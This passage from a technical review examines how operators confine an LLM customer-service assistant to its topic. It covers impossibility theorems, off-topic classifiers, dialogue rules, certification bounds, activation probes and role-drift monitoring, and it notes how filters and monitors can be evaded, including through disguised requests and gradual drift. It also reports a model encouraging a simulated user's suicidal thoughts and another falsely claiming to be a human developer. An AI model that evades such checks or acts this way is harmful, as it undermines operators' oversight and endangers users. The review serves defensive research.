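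Such a test is impossible with free text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token messages. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that no program could examine an arbitrary model and always decide correctly whether it behaves well on every input. If such a verifier existed, someone could build a model that ran the verifier on itself and then did the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

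This argument does not rule out a proof for one particular model. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) notes that exact evaluation is possible for restricted systems with inputs of fixed length, and every deployed model has a maximum context. The router maker's obstacle is that there are too many inputs to test individually, so only a mathematical argument could cover them all. Emde and colleagues obtain their bound with such an argument, but they add a second model instead of relying on the prompt.

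### Limits that obedience would not remove

Some theoretical limits would apply even to a model that followed its prompt perfectly. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) proves that errors cannot fall below a certain level if the prompt contains too little information to distinguish tasks with different correct answers. For example, "Help customers with our routers" does not specify whether the assistant should explain how to connect an R4 to a rival's router.

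Another theorem in the same paper concerns rules that exclude the answer a user wants. If the permitted answers fall short of the user's ideal by at least 0.4 on some scale in 5% of requests, the user's expected loss is at least proportional to 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. More data or a larger model cannot remove this loss. The router maker intends this loss for essay requests but would not want it for borderline router questions.

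### When a low error rate is enough

These theorems don't establish how often a system fails with ordinary customers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states that its own results about filters are compatible with an average error rate arbitrarily close to zero. An operator that needs only a low error rate can therefore accept the argument and still use a prompt alone, if testing shows that the rate is low enough.

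Determined users complicate this, because they do not choose their requests at random. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound, which holds if no outcome has a negative loss:

expected loss per request ≥ share of hostile requests × their success rate × loss from each success

Suppose one request in 100,000 is hostile and 90% of the hostile requests succeed. If each success costs the company five cents in computing, the average loss is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per request. If each success leads to a fraudulent payment of $1 million, the average loss is at least $9 per request, even if the assistant never makes a mistake with ordinary customers. The router maker's essay problem is close to the first case.

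### Retrieval

The argument also applies to retrieval, because retrieved passages are part of the context and do not remove the knowledge stored in the model. In An and colleagues' test, irrelevant passages were enough to break a limit on which sources the model may use, even without a hostile customer.

Pant and colleagues apply their theorem to retrieved text that changes whether a model refuses or calls a tool. Even if the router maker retrieves text only from its own manuals, customers still write the questions.

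The original RAG formula limited each passage's influence to its search weight, but it didn't limit the influence of the customer's question, because the model read the question alongside every passage.

### Filters and probes

The fourth premise also applies to filters and probes, since nobody can run them on 10⁴⁷ messages either. The second premise does not apply to all of them. A customer's message cannot stop a program from searching answers for a rival's brand name. A language model that judges requests is easier to manipulate, because it reads the customer's text in its own context. Pant and colleagues therefore exclude from their theorem any system in which a mechanism outside the model decides on tool calls, as well as models that process trusted and untrusted text separately.

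A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Amer and colleagues prove that, if a model can produce any finite text, such a filter exists only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. A program can check text against a list of banned phrases, but no program can perfectly enforce a ban on all false statements of arithmetic, because no algorithm can tell every false statement from every true one.

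Real answers have a maximum length, so a perfect filter always exists in principle, though no general method can construct it for every policy and length. Someone must first specify exactly which texts the policy forbids, and that may be the harder task for a rule such as "discuss only our routers".

Limits on actions are easier to enforce. Amer and colleagues show that a program that observes every action and can stop it can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. Such a program could prevent the assistant from paying a refund, but not from promising one.

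Another theorem by Wolf and colleagues covers software that generates several answers and releases the one with the best behaviour score. Choosing from 100 answers adds only log 100 / β to the sufficient length, or about half a sentence when β is 10. The theorem does not cover a check that can reject all 100 answers, because it assumes that the software always releases one.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case against filters. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are believed to take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. They construct harmful prompts whose purpose depends on the solution to such a puzzle, and a model that has time to solve it. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell these prompts from innocent ones. A related theorem covers filters on outputs, including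 those that run for longer than the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude from this that safety requires access to a model's internals, but their proof shows only that some models defeat every fast prompt filter. They concede that the model they construct may be contrived. The proof does not show that the router maker's model is one of these models, or that reading activations would solve the problem. The theorem also requires a wide variety of innocent prompts, so it would not apply to the menu of 200 questions.

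Changing the activations does escape the 2023 theorem, which assumes that both the weights and the activations stay as training left them. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), much the same group derived a lower bound on the behaviour of a steered model. It assumes that a straight boundary separates the model's internal representations of good and bad answers, and that steering pushes across this boundary. If B₀ is the average score without steering, r the strength of the steering and k a constant that depends on the model, then:

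score with steering ≥ tanh(k × r + arctanh B₀)

For k = 1 and r = 3, a customer's text that lowers the unsteered score to −0.9 leaves the steered score at 0.91 or higher. If every answer is either good (+1) or bad (−1), at least 95% of the steered answers are good. But if the text lowers the unsteered score to −0.9999, the bound falls to −0.96, which is almost no protection. The operator could increase the strength to counter any particular text, but the formula gives no single strength that works for all texts. Stronger steering also makes the model worse at ordinary questions. In the researchers' analysis, this loss starts small and grows with the square of the strength, so if the router maker increased the protection, the model would give more wrong answers about routers.

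## Checking requests and answers from outside the model

The router maker can also leave the answering model unchanged and put other programs around it. A classifier can decide whether a customer's message concerns routers before the model sees it. The search software can stop if no manual page matches the question well, and dialogue rules can set the reply to certain messages. After the model answers, another program can compare the answer with the manual, and ordinary code can limit what the assistant does with its tools. All of these checks add some delay, and most also block some legitimate router questions.

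### Off-topic classifiers

An off-topic classifier reads the system prompt and the customer's message and estimates the probability that the message is off topic. The operator's software declines the message if this probability is above a chosen threshold. Training a classifier takes many labelled messages, which an operator does not have before launch.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, used GPT-4o to invent the messages. The team, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency and the National University of Singapore, got more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a message, and in half of them the message was off topic. They fine-tuned two small models on some of these pairs: a cross-encoder, which reads the system prompt and the message as a single text, and a bi-encoder, which turns each into numbers separately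 and then compares the numbers.

The table shows results, in percent, for 17,201 pairs held back from training. The last column follows from the other two if half of these pairs were also on topic.

| Method | Refusals that were correct | Off-topic messages caught | Proper messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 99 | 95 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate classifier | 95 | 99 | 5 |
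| GPT-4o with only an instruction in its prompt | 94 | 97 | 6 |
| Threshold on embedding similarity | 97 | 42 | 1 |

The instruction alone caught almost as many off-topic messages as the best classifier, so the classifier's main advantage was that it wrongly refused fewer on-topic ones. If 950 of every 1,000 messages to the router maker are router questions, the cross-encoder would wrongly refuse about 10 of them and the instruction about 59. About one in six of the cross-encoder's refusals would still be a mistake, because off-topic messages are much rarer than in the test. The two fine-tuned models took 27 and 31 milliseconds per message on a single NVIDIA T4 processor, which customers would hardly notice.

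Messages invented by other language models gave similar results. But real off-topic messages may be harder to recognise than invented ones, as Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) had already found at NVIDIA in *CantTalkAboutThis*. They generated 1,080 conversations with off-topic turns to train answering models, not separate classifiers, to stay on topic. Most of the invented turns changed the subject abruptly, like asking for a book recommendation just after booking a flight to Miami. A question about the best beaches near Miami is also outside a flight-booking assistant's task, but it follows naturally from the conversation.

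Two experts then wrote 100 off-topic messages for 20 banking conversations. GPT-4 Turbo declined 74.0% of the invented messages but only 52.5% of the experts'. NVIDIA's fine-tuned model, which has 43 billion weights, declined 99.2% and 74.7% respectively, and wrongly declined 0.5% of on-topic messages. The scoring relied on phrases such as "I am sorry", so it may have missed replies that declined in other words.

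Real customers' messages can be harder still. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested off-topic checks at the bank JPMorgan on 200 real queries to a help chatbot for a cash-management product. People had labelled 46 of them as off topic. The best check was a model with 1 billion weights, trained on 250 real queries and 250 invented off-topic ones. It was right on 76% of the queries, whereas accepting every query would have been right on 77%.

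A check can score high accuracy while missing most off-topic queries if those queries are rare, so Lakara and colleagues also report macro F1, an average over the two classes that falls when a check ignores the rarer one. The trained model scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45. The published accuracy and macro F1 figures imply that the trained model caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly refused about 24 of the 154 proper ones, while GPT-5.2 caught about 2 and wrongly refused about 12. Another language model wrote GPT-5.2's instructions, so it might have done better with instructions from a careful engineer. The test is small and covers one product, but the trained model's false refusal rate of around 16% is far above the 1% in the Singapore test.

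Some other recent checks look much better on their developers' own tests. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its classifier wrongly flagged 1 of 238 permitted requests and missed 6 of 369 violations, taking about 22 milliseconds per request. The violations were of a general policy, not specifically off-topic requests. Because the test included only 238 permitted requests, the true rate of wrongly flagged requests could be above 2%.

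Speed now seems to be a smaller problem than accuracy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a check in commercial use, requires 90% of calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. The measured median was 19 to 25 milliseconds and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61, excluding network delays. The check is fast partly because it rejects any prompt over 4,096 tokens without checking its content. This rule rejected 2.1% of real traffic, presumably including some legitimate prompts. It would also reject a router customer's question if a pasted error log pushed it over the limit.

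### A minimum retrieval score

If a message passes the classifier, the software searches the manuals. A question about history should match router manuals poorly, so the operator can refuse any question whose retrieval scores are too low. This check adds almost no time, since the search calculates the scores anyway.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant for railway engineers that works this way. It uses cosine similarity, which divides the usual retrieval score by the lengths of the two embeddings, so that the result always lies between −1 and 1:

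similarity = (q · z) / (|q| × |z|)

The assistant rejects a question if its average similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3. A second threshold, of 0.5, applies after the model has written its answer.

The router example used invented embeddings of (3, 1.4) for the passage on resetting and (1, 4) for the passage on lights. A question at (2, 1) has similarities of 1.00 and 0.65 to these passages, an average of 0.83, so it passes. An essay request at (2, −1) has similarities of 0.62 and −0.22, an average of 0.20, so it fails.

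Averaging can cause false refusals. If the manual page that answers a question has a similarity of 0.9 and the four other retrieved pages score 0.1 each, the average is 0.26 and the software rejects a question it could have answered. Using the highest similarity would avoid this, but a single accidental match would let an off-topic question through. A disguised request is likely to pass with either method, because it contains the words that router manuals use.

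Similarity also measures only whether a passage and a question are about the same thing. In their work on sufficient context, Joren and colleagues showed that a passage can be highly relevant and still lack the answer. In the Singapore test, a similarity threshold missed 58% of off-topic messages. That test compared messages with system prompts, not retrieved passages, but the result is a reason to treat a retrieval threshold as a coarse filter.

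### Rules on the dialogue

For some subjects the router maker may want a fixed procedure. Whenever a customer asks for a refund, for example, the assistant should refer them to the staff, however they phrase it. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, introduced NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for rules of this kind. The operator writes each rule as a "flow", a short script that sets out what should follow a certain kind of message. The toolkit's software sits between the customer and the model, and handles a message in three steps:

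1. A language model turns the message into a short standard description, such as "ask for refund". The software helps it by supplying the most similar examples from a database.
2. If the description matches one of the operator's flows, the software takes the next step from the flow. Otherwise, the model decides on a next step itself.
3. The model writes a reply that carries out this step, or the software sends a fixed text.

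Only the second step works like a rule in an ordinary program, and only when a flow matches. If the model describes a refund request as a general complaint, the refund flow never starts. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the toolkit's effectiveness therefore depends closely on the search for similar examples. Rebedea and colleagues found that the toolkit needed at least three examples of each kind of message to work well.

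The three steps took about three times as much time and money as a normal reply. Models have become cheaper and faster since 2023, which makes this easier to afford, but three calls made in sequence will always take longer than one.

The toolkit can also ask a language model whether a request or a reply is harmful. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and checks on both, the system blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. The model alone blocked 93% of harmful requests. The test did not cover harmless off-topic requests, which are harder to define.

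Fixed rules can block too many requests because they are triggered by particular words. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes an assistant for questions about university policy, reports that strict rules often led to dead ends when a valid question contained a forbidden term. In these cases, the system now searches for related permitted content and offers a rephrased question to click on, which adds about 150 milliseconds. The developers leave to later studies whether users like the suggestions and whether the suggestions are often wrong.

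A check that reads one message at a time can also miss a gradual change of subject. A customer might go from resetting a router to home networks in general, then to networking coursework, without any single message standing out. Sreedhar and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested became easier to distract as conversations grew longer. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that existing safeguards mostly judge single outputs, although harm often builds up over a conversation. Their system monitors the whole interaction and intervenes when it drifts. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools.

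### Comparing the answer with its sources

After the model writes an answer, a groundedness check tests whether the retrieved passages support it. NeMo Guardrails gives a language model the passages and the answer and prompts it to output yes or no, depending on whether the answer follows from the passages alone. The operator can then withhold an unsupported answer or replace it with an apology.

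To test the check, Rebedea and colleagues took questions with passages and correct answers, and had a language model rewrite half the answers to look similar but no longer follow from the passage. Two OpenAI models of the time judged about 80% of the answers correctly.

An accuracy of 80% would be too low for the router maker to block answers automatically. Suppose the manual supports 950 of every 1,000 answers and the check is wrong equally often about supported and unsupported ones. It would catch 40 of the 50 unsupported answers but also flag 190 supported ones. Current models would surely do better, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's 93% agreement with people on the related question of sufficient context suggests. The operator also wouldn't have to block every flagged answer. *Carolina Guide* automatically corrects minor violations in a draft and rejects only drafts with major ones.

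To check an answer written without documents, the toolkit generates several answers to the same question and tests whether they agree, on the theory that invented facts vary from one attempt to the next. On 20 questions with a false premise, GPT-3.5 Turbo alone declined or warned the user 65% of the time, and adding the check raised this to 95%. But the check only measures consistency. If the router assistant gives "ten seconds" from stored knowledge every time, its answers agree even though they contradict the manual.

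A groundedness check would catch that error if the search had found the right page. It cannot catch a misprint in the manual or detect when a correct answer came from the model's training.

### Limits on tools

When a model calls a tool, the operator's software can test the request before carrying it out. If the router maker let its assistant pay small refunds, a few lines of code could require that the order belong to the logged-in customer and that the refund be under $50 and no more than the customer paid. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) classes NeMo's limits on outside applications as security guardrails, separate from its limits on topics.

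No argument in the conversation can change these checks, and they cover the kind of rule that models broke most often in McCauley and colleagues' test. They add negligible delay, and their false refusals are predictable. For example, a customer owed $60 has to wait for the staff. But the code cannot judge whether the customer is telling the truth about a broken router, or stop the assistant from promising a refund.

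False refusals accumulate when an operator combines checks. If four independent checks each stop 2% of proper questions, together they stop about 7.8% (1 − 0.98⁴).

### Domain certification

Testing these checks cannot give a bound that holds for every prompt. Emde and colleagues obtain one by limiting the probability of particular answers.

They first divide possible answers into three groups. The first is the target domain, such as answers to medical questions. The second, F, contains answers that the operator wants to prevent. The third is harmless text outside the domain that nobody has a reason to extract, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times. Instructions for tax fraud clearly belong in F. A love poem is harmless, but an operator might still put it in F to avoid paying for the computing.

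An atomic certificate covers a single answer y. A model L has one with bound ε_y if:

L(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x

L(y | x) is the probability that the model gives exactly the answer y to the prompt x. A domain certificate requires one bound, ε, for all the forbidden answers:

L(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F

For an ordinary language model, the only known bound of this kind is the useless one of 1. The researchers therefore propose an algorithm, VALID, that combines the main model L with a small "guide" model, G. They train G from scratch on nothing but text from the domain. G also never sees the prompt, so nothing a customer writes can change the probability G(y) that it gives to an answer. For each request:

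1. L writes an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. The software calculates log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)), which shows how much more likely the answer is under L than under G.
3. If the result is at most k × N, the software releases the answer. The operator chooses k, and a smaller k is stricter.
4. Otherwise the software discards the answer and L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines the request.

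The limit grows with N because the ratio also grows with N. If L gives each token of a good answer twice the probability that G does, the ratio is 2 for a one-token answer and about 1,000 for a ten-token answer, so a fixed limit would reject long answers regardless of their subject.

The bound follows from the third step. The software releases y only if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), so each attempt produces and releases y with at most that probability. Over T attempts, the probability that the whole system, M, gives the answer is:

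M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side, which is why the bound holds for all prompts.

Suppose two answers are each ten tokens long, with k = 2 and T = 1. L gives every token in both answers a probability of 0.1. G gives each token a probability of 0.05 in the first answer, which is in the domain, and 0.01 in the second, which is outside it.

| | In-domain answer | Out-of-domain answer |
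|---|---|---|
| L(y \| x) | 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
| G(y) | 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³ | 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ |
| Bound, 2²⁰ × G(y) | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Is L(y \| x) within the bound? | Yes, released | No, rejected |

The main model, L, is equally likely to write either answer, so the result depends on the guide model, G. Per token, the first answer is 2 times as likely under L as under G, and the second is 10 times as likely. Setting k = 2 allows a factor of up to 4, so the first answer passes and the second is rejected.

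The software might release the second answer in reply to some other prompt, but only if L gave it a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁴ given that prompt. An attacker who wants the answer would therefore have to find a prompt that makes the main model extremely unlikely to write it, whereas most attacks are designed to make the wanted answer more likely.

### Results of the certificate

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. The main models had 2 or 8 billion weights, and the guide models had between 34 and 184 million. With k set so that the system rejected 10% of in-domain samples, 95% of the out-of-domain samples had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three tests. For the medical system, they also compared each bound with the probability that the main model assigned to the same answer after an ordinary question. In the median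 case, the bound was lower by a factor of about 10²⁴.

At k = 5.35, VALID rejected 99% of out-of-domain medical samples and only 1% of in-domain ones. But a larger k weakens the guarantee. In the ten-token example, increasing k from 2 to 5.35 would raise the bound for the out-of-domain answer from about 10⁻¹⁴ to about 10⁻⁴.

The domain certificate requires rejecting more in-domain answers, because it has to hold for every sample in the test set, not just 95% of them. A certificate of 10⁻⁵ for the medical system meant rejecting 15% of in-domain answers. The researchers also measured the loss in performance on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, counting a question as correct only if the main model chose the right option and VALID would have released the full correct answer.

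| Domain certificate | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The stricter certificate cost about a third of the correct answers, probably too many for a router helpline.

Letting the main model try again recovers some of the loss. Allowing five attempts instead of one cut false rejections roughly in half, while the bound grew only fivefold. If rejections were pure chance, five attempts would have removed nearly all of them, so some questions must repeatedly lead to rejected answers. Repeated attempts also take time. The software can only check a complete answer, so customers cannot watch the reply appear word by word, as they can with most chatbots.

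A guide model takes fairly little compute to train. The medical one took about two hours on eight high-end processors. A guide model also does not have to be good at answering questions. In a test on artificial sorting tasks, a small model trained only on the domain completed 60% to 67% of sequences correctly, compared with over 91% for the larger general model, so an operator would not use the small model by itself.

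### Answers that the certificate does not cover

G receives the answer without the question, so its score reflects only whether the answer sounds like the domain. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax-advice chatbot that replies "Once a year." This is a good answer for someone who asks how often a tax report is due, but terrible advice for someone who asks how often to shower. G(y) is the same in both cases, so VALID might release the answer to the shower question too. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answers, since G would give a low probability to a sentence about showers.

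The medical test included only answers of at least ten tokens and excluded out-of-domain answers that could also have been medical, such as "10 million people every year". This makes sense for measuring the method, but a real customer service chatbot gives many short answers.

G also captures little of what a sentence means, and the researchers say that it often cannot distinguish a statement from its opposite. "Hold the button for ten seconds", "Hold the button for fifteen seconds" and a sentence that approves a refund all sound equally like a router manual. VALID therefore helps enforce limits on subject, but does little to enforce limits on sources or authority.

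The most important limitation is that each bound covers only one exact answer. An operator cannot list everything in F, so the researchers calculate the domain certificate on a finite test set of unwanted answers. Even within that set, the bounds add up. At ten requests a second, a bound of 10⁻⁹ allows any one answer about 0.3 times a year on average, so the same bounds on 1,000 different answers allow up to 315 such answers a year on average.

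For the whole forbidden domain, adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers of N tokens gives:

2^(kN) × T × (probability that G writes any of them)

With ten tokens, k = 2 and T = 1, the multiplier is about a million. To keep the total below 10⁻⁹, G would have to write forbidden text less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which nobody could confirm by sampling. For an essay of 300 tokens, the multiplier is about 10¹⁸⁰. The true risk may be far lower than the calculated limit, but the certificate does not prove it. The router maker could therefore prove that its assistant will almost never produce one particular essay, but not that it will almost never write any essay at all.

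Later work on certification bounds the probability of any harmful answer to a given prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that nobody can calculate this probability exactly, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Plain sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero because harmful answers are so rare. The paper's method steers the model towards such answers to get a tighter bound.

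*Lumos* (2025) certified two small models on ten requests, each combined with 50 randomly chosen attack texts. On average, the probability of a safe answer lay between 39% and 90% for the Llama model and between 52% and 76% for the Qwen model. Unlike VALID's bounds, these intervals cover all the answers a model might give, but they hold only for the requests and kinds of attack that the researchers sampled.

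## Monitoring the model's internal state

If the router maker runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can add internal monitoring to its external checks. A filter may misclassify a disguised essay request as a router question. But the model can only write the essay if its activations somehow reflect that the customer wants one, so a program that reads those activations might detect the request.

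Reading a model's activations only produces a score, which the operator's software uses to block or allow the request. Activation steering changes the answer itself, and a direction in the activations that works well for detecting a behaviour can work poorly for producing it.

Software can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This doesn't require access to the activations, so it counts as an external check. If the reasoning includes "this is really an essay request, but the customer mentions an R4", a simple program could stop the answer. However, the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

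### How to build a probe

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The router maker could build a simple probe for off-topic requests in much the same way:

1. Engineers collect requests and label each one 1 (off topic) or 0 (about routers).
2. They run each request through the model and save the activations of one layer near the middle, which gives a list of numbers for every token.
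3. They average these lists over the tokens, so that each request has a single list, x, whatever its length.
4. They fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the formula below gives high probabilities for off-topic requests and low ones for router questions.
5. They choose a threshold, using requests that played no part in the fitting.

P(off topic) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The fitting software calculates a penalty of −ln p for each request, where p is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. It then adjusts w and b to minimize the total penalty.

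Real lists have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose w is (2, −1) and b is −1, an essay request has average activations of (3, 1), and a router question has (1, 3):

Essay: 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 4, which gives a probability of 98%

Router question: 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 − 1 = −2, which gives a probability of 12%

With a threshold of 50%, the software would decline the essay and allow the router question. The probe adds almost no computation to a reply, because the model computes the activations anyway.

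### IBM's comparison of six methods

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared a probe with a system prompt and several kinds of retraining. The study, from IBM, concerns a model that should do certain tasks and refuse everything else. The fullest comparison used Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and six methods:

- System prompt: two sentences that name the permitted tasks and tell the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that."
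- Fine-tuning: training on correct answers to proper requests and on the fixed refusal for other requests.
- Preference training: training on pairs of answers, in which the correct answer is the better one for proper requests and the refusal is the better one for the rest.
- Probe: a small neural network that reads the average activations of every layer, not just one.
- Circuit breakers: training that keeps the activations for proper requests close to what they were, and turns those for off-task requests at right angles to their old direction. The model then often produces the same token over and over when it receives an off-task request.
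- Fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers.

All the trained methods also kept the system prompt in the context.

In the first test, the model had to accept six types of task: judging the sentiment of a text, detecting toxic language, summarising, completing texts, writing stories and continuing dialogues. The training examples of what to refuse were maths problems and exercises in working out the result of a described function. In the second test, the researchers swapped the two groups. Both tests also included types of request that had not appeared in training, such as quiz questions and recipes. The table shows the refusal rates, as percentages, for proper requests, familiar off-task requests and unfamiliar off-task requests, in that order.

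| Method | Six permitted task types | Two permitted task types |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 / 70 / 42 | 16 / 33 / 28 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 / 95 / 28 | 0 / 99 / 52 |
| Preference training | 1 / 100 / 54 | 1 / 100 / 78 |
| Probe | 19 / 100 / 91 | 4 / 100 / 93 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 / 100 / 79 | 16 / 100 / 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 / 100 / 54 | 26 / 100 / 64 |

The probe caught far more unfamiliar requests than the prompt, but in the first test it also refused nearly twice as many legitimate ones. At those rates, if 950 of every 1,000 requests were router questions, the prompt would wrongly refuse 95 of them and answer 29 off-topic requests. The probe would answer 4 or 5 off-topic requests but refuse about 180 router questions. Preference training would refuse about 10 router questions and answer 23 off-topic requests, so a support department would probably prefer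 it to both.

In the second test, the probe did better than the prompt on both measures. But the researchers counted only the probe's own classifications, while the system prompt was still in the context and would still have caused refusals. Together, the two would refuse between 16% and 20% of proper requests, depending on how often they refused the same ones. To get the probe's 4% refusal rate, an operator would have to remove the instruction from the prompt, and probably retrain the probe without it.

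In both tests, circuit breakers refused as many proper requests as the prompt did, but they caught 79% and 96% of unfamiliar off-task requests, compared with 42% and 28% for the prompt. This improvement comes from changing the model's weights rather than monitoring its internal state. Yunis and colleagues also counted replies of repeated tokens as refusals, though a customer would see a broken reply. The results also varied widely with small changes in training length.

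In the first test, ordinary fine-tuning caught fewer unfamiliar requests than the prompt alone, which fits the poor results of simple fine-tuning in *OffTopicEval*. It did much better when the training data included more varied off-task requests. Fine-tuning also improved the answers to on-task requests, raising their score in the first test from 0.25 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In further tests, most methods worked with as few as 128 examples, and the probe's performance varied least with the amount of data. However, the probe did poorly on smaller models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights. It was among the strongest methods against users who tried to get around the limit, though no method was close to perfect against them.

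The IBM study tested small, older models with a very short system prompt. With the much longer prompts of *OffTopicEval*, Claude Opus 4.1 made few errors of either kind, so an operator who can choose a strong model may have less to gain from a probe. The IBM study is good evidence that a probe can recognise requests that a weak model fails to refuse. But it included no separate classifier trained on the text of the same requests, so it does not show that the operator has to read activations to recognise them.

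### Detecting answers that depart from the documents

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect answers that contradict or go beyond the retrieved documents, using two signals inside the model. One measures how much an answer draws on the retrieved text through the attention heads, and the other measures how much stored knowledge the feed-forward layers add.

To compute the context signal for an answer token, the software finds the 10% of context tokens that a given attention head attends to most. It averages the last-layer activations of those tokens and calculates the cosine similarity between that average and the activations of the answer token. A high similarity suggests that the model used the context the head attended to.

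For the stored-knowledge signal, the software converts the activations just before and just after a feed-forward layer into probabilities for the next token, and measures how far apart the two sets are. Suppose "fifteen" has a probability of 70% before the layer and 30% after it, while "ten" rises from 20% to 60% (invented figures). That layer has added a lot, and the score is high. The method then combines the two signals:

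score = α × stored-knowledge signals − β × context signals

Here α and β are positive numbers fitted to labelled answers. The software adds up the signals from selected heads and layers and averages the score over the answer's tokens. A high score means the answer probably departs from the documents.

In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the context signal was higher in faithful answers for 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads. Later feed-forward layers added more in unfaithful answers. The heads had often attended to the right text, but the model lost the information before it answered. Sun and colleagues found that disturbing these heads and layers disrupted the model's predictions of faithful answers more than disturbing others did. The signals therefore seem to measure part of the cause of unfaithful answers.

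The researchers compared their method with many others on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked unsupported and contradictory statements. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen unfaithful answer higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Model | ReDeEP, token by token | Best method using documents and answer | Best other method using activations |
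|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.733 | 0.729 | 0.716 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 | 0.678 | 0.709 |

ReDeEP came first each time, but on Llama 2 7B it led a method that needs no activations by only 0.004. Its lead on Llama 3 8B was substantial, but even there it would rank a faithful and an unfaithful answer in the wrong order one time in four. It detected 80% of the unfaithful answers, and the published figures imply that about 36% of the answers it flagged were faithful. The share of false alarms would be higher for an assistant whose answers are mostly supported. A stronger language model that compares each answer with the documents might do better than the external methods available in 2024.

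A comparison with the manual cannot detect when a correct answer comes from stored knowledge, and the accuracy figures don't show whether ReDeEP can, because the annotators marked only statements that the documents did not support. When the correct answer was already in the model's stored knowledge, its copying heads used the documents more accurately and its feed-forward layers added less than in unfaithful answers. So if the router assistant correctly gives fifteen seconds and also has that figure stored from training, ReDeEP may not show which source it used.

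The software can also use these signals to change the answer. When a token's score passes a threshold, it amplifies the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward layers. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers more truthful overall, but the researchers claim only that the method reduces errors "to a certain extent".

### Drift away from the assistant role

Monitoring might also help with limits on an assistant's role, such as a rule against claiming to be a person. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts per role and the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations over the answers in each role, did the same for the model's ordinary answers, and subtracted:

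Assistant Axis = average activations as the usual assistant − average activations in other roles

Software can then multiply the activations for any new answer by the corresponding numbers in this list and add the results. A high total means the model is close to its usual role.

Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim another identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still identified itself as Qwen, a language model. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The router maker's rule is meant to prevent this sort of claim.

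The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing. They drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In one case, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well, and practical how-to questions tended to bring the model back toward the assistant end.

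Router support consists largely of how-to questions, so this kind of drift is probably uncommon there. The models had no system prompt in these conversations, so the results do not show how well an operator's instructions would keep the model in its role. The axis would also be of little use for enforcing a subject limit, because a model that writes a school essay is behaving like an ordinary helpful assistant, and writing help caused hardly any drift.

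Lu and colleagues also used the axis to change answers, with a method they call activation capping. With h for the activations of a token, v for the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ for the lowest position they allow:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

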